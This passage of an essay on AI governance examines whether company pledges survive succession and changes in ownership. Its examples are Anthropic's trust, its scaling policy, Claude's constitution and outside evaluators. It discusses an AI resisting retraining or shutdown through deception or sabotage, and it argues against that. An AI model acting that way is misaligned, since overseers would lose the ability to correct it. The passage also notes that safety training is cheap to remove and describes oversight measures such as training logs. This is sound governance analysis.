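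In Vanberg's experiment, people were much less likely to keep a promise somebody else had made than one they had made themselves. A new manager who inherits a pledge is in a similar position, and may see it as another old policy that gets in the way of the work. The employees who cared most about a promise may also be the most likely to leave when the company weakens it, which makes it easier to weaken it again.

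Ownership also matters, because investors who buy shares after a company has made a commitment never agreed to it and can usually replace the directors. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to deal with this, giving the trustees the right to choose some of the board and eventually most of it. But the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

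Succession is the hardest problem. A founder can be as sincere as the young Russian was and still know nothing about who will run the company in ten years. If a future chief executive disagrees with the founder, that is a change in the company's values rather than a case of giving in to temptation. None of the three theories gives the new executive much reason to carry out a plan he never adopted.

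Companies have some advantages over individuals, however. They can write a promise down, appoint someone to oversee it and divide authority so that one person's craving doesn't decide what the company does. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, protects employees who report violations and has agreed not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted small lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late, though it responded by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

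These arrangements amount to enforcement within the company, since some employees can penalize others. The arrangements can stop a manager who cuts corners, but they are much weaker when the board and the chief executive agree on a change, as they did in February 2026. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Such a rule would be easy to check and cheap to keep, and a successor who broke it could not plausibly claim to be interpreting it.

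### Values placed in the AI itself

A company can also try to build restraint into its product. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to shape the model's character. The constitution includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should also refuse to help with lesser illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks.

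Anthropic's reasoning is close to MacAskill and Davidson's. The company wants Claude to be able to refuse an illegitimate order, as soldiers and officials could. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it relies on fair methods such as winning elections or on fraud and coercion, whether courts and the press could still limit the resulting power, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

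Customers and most employees can't retrain Claude to remove these refusals, so against them the refusals work like an internalized value. The refusals offer much less protection against whoever controls the training. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic assumed that anyone holding a model's weights could almost certainly remove such training for less than 1% of the cost of making the model, or less than $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

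Under its constitution, Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining or shutdown, even if Anthropic's leaders are behaving very badly. This limit is reasonable because nobody can yet verify what values a model has, and a model that resisted correction would be dangerous if its training had gone wrong. But Anthropic could also use retraining to remove a good model's scruples, so Claude's refusals restrain the company only as long as it chooses to keep them.

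Training a more obedient model might still take time and attract attention, because the people who prepare the data and run the training could refuse or tell the press. Claude now does part of this work, and a controller who wanted a more obedient successor might have to build it without Claude's help. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also planned to log all important development work once AI could greatly accelerate research, and to search the logs for training that departed from the constitution. It recommended that companies limit what even a chief executive can do with internal models, but it would not promise to do this alone.

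Outside evaluators could make secret retraining harder. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. They can report what they find, but they can't stop the company from acting, and their access depends on Anthropic. Anthropic published the new text when it weakened its scaling policy, so everyone could compare it with the old one, but it would not have to publish anything if it trained a private copy of Claude without the refusals.
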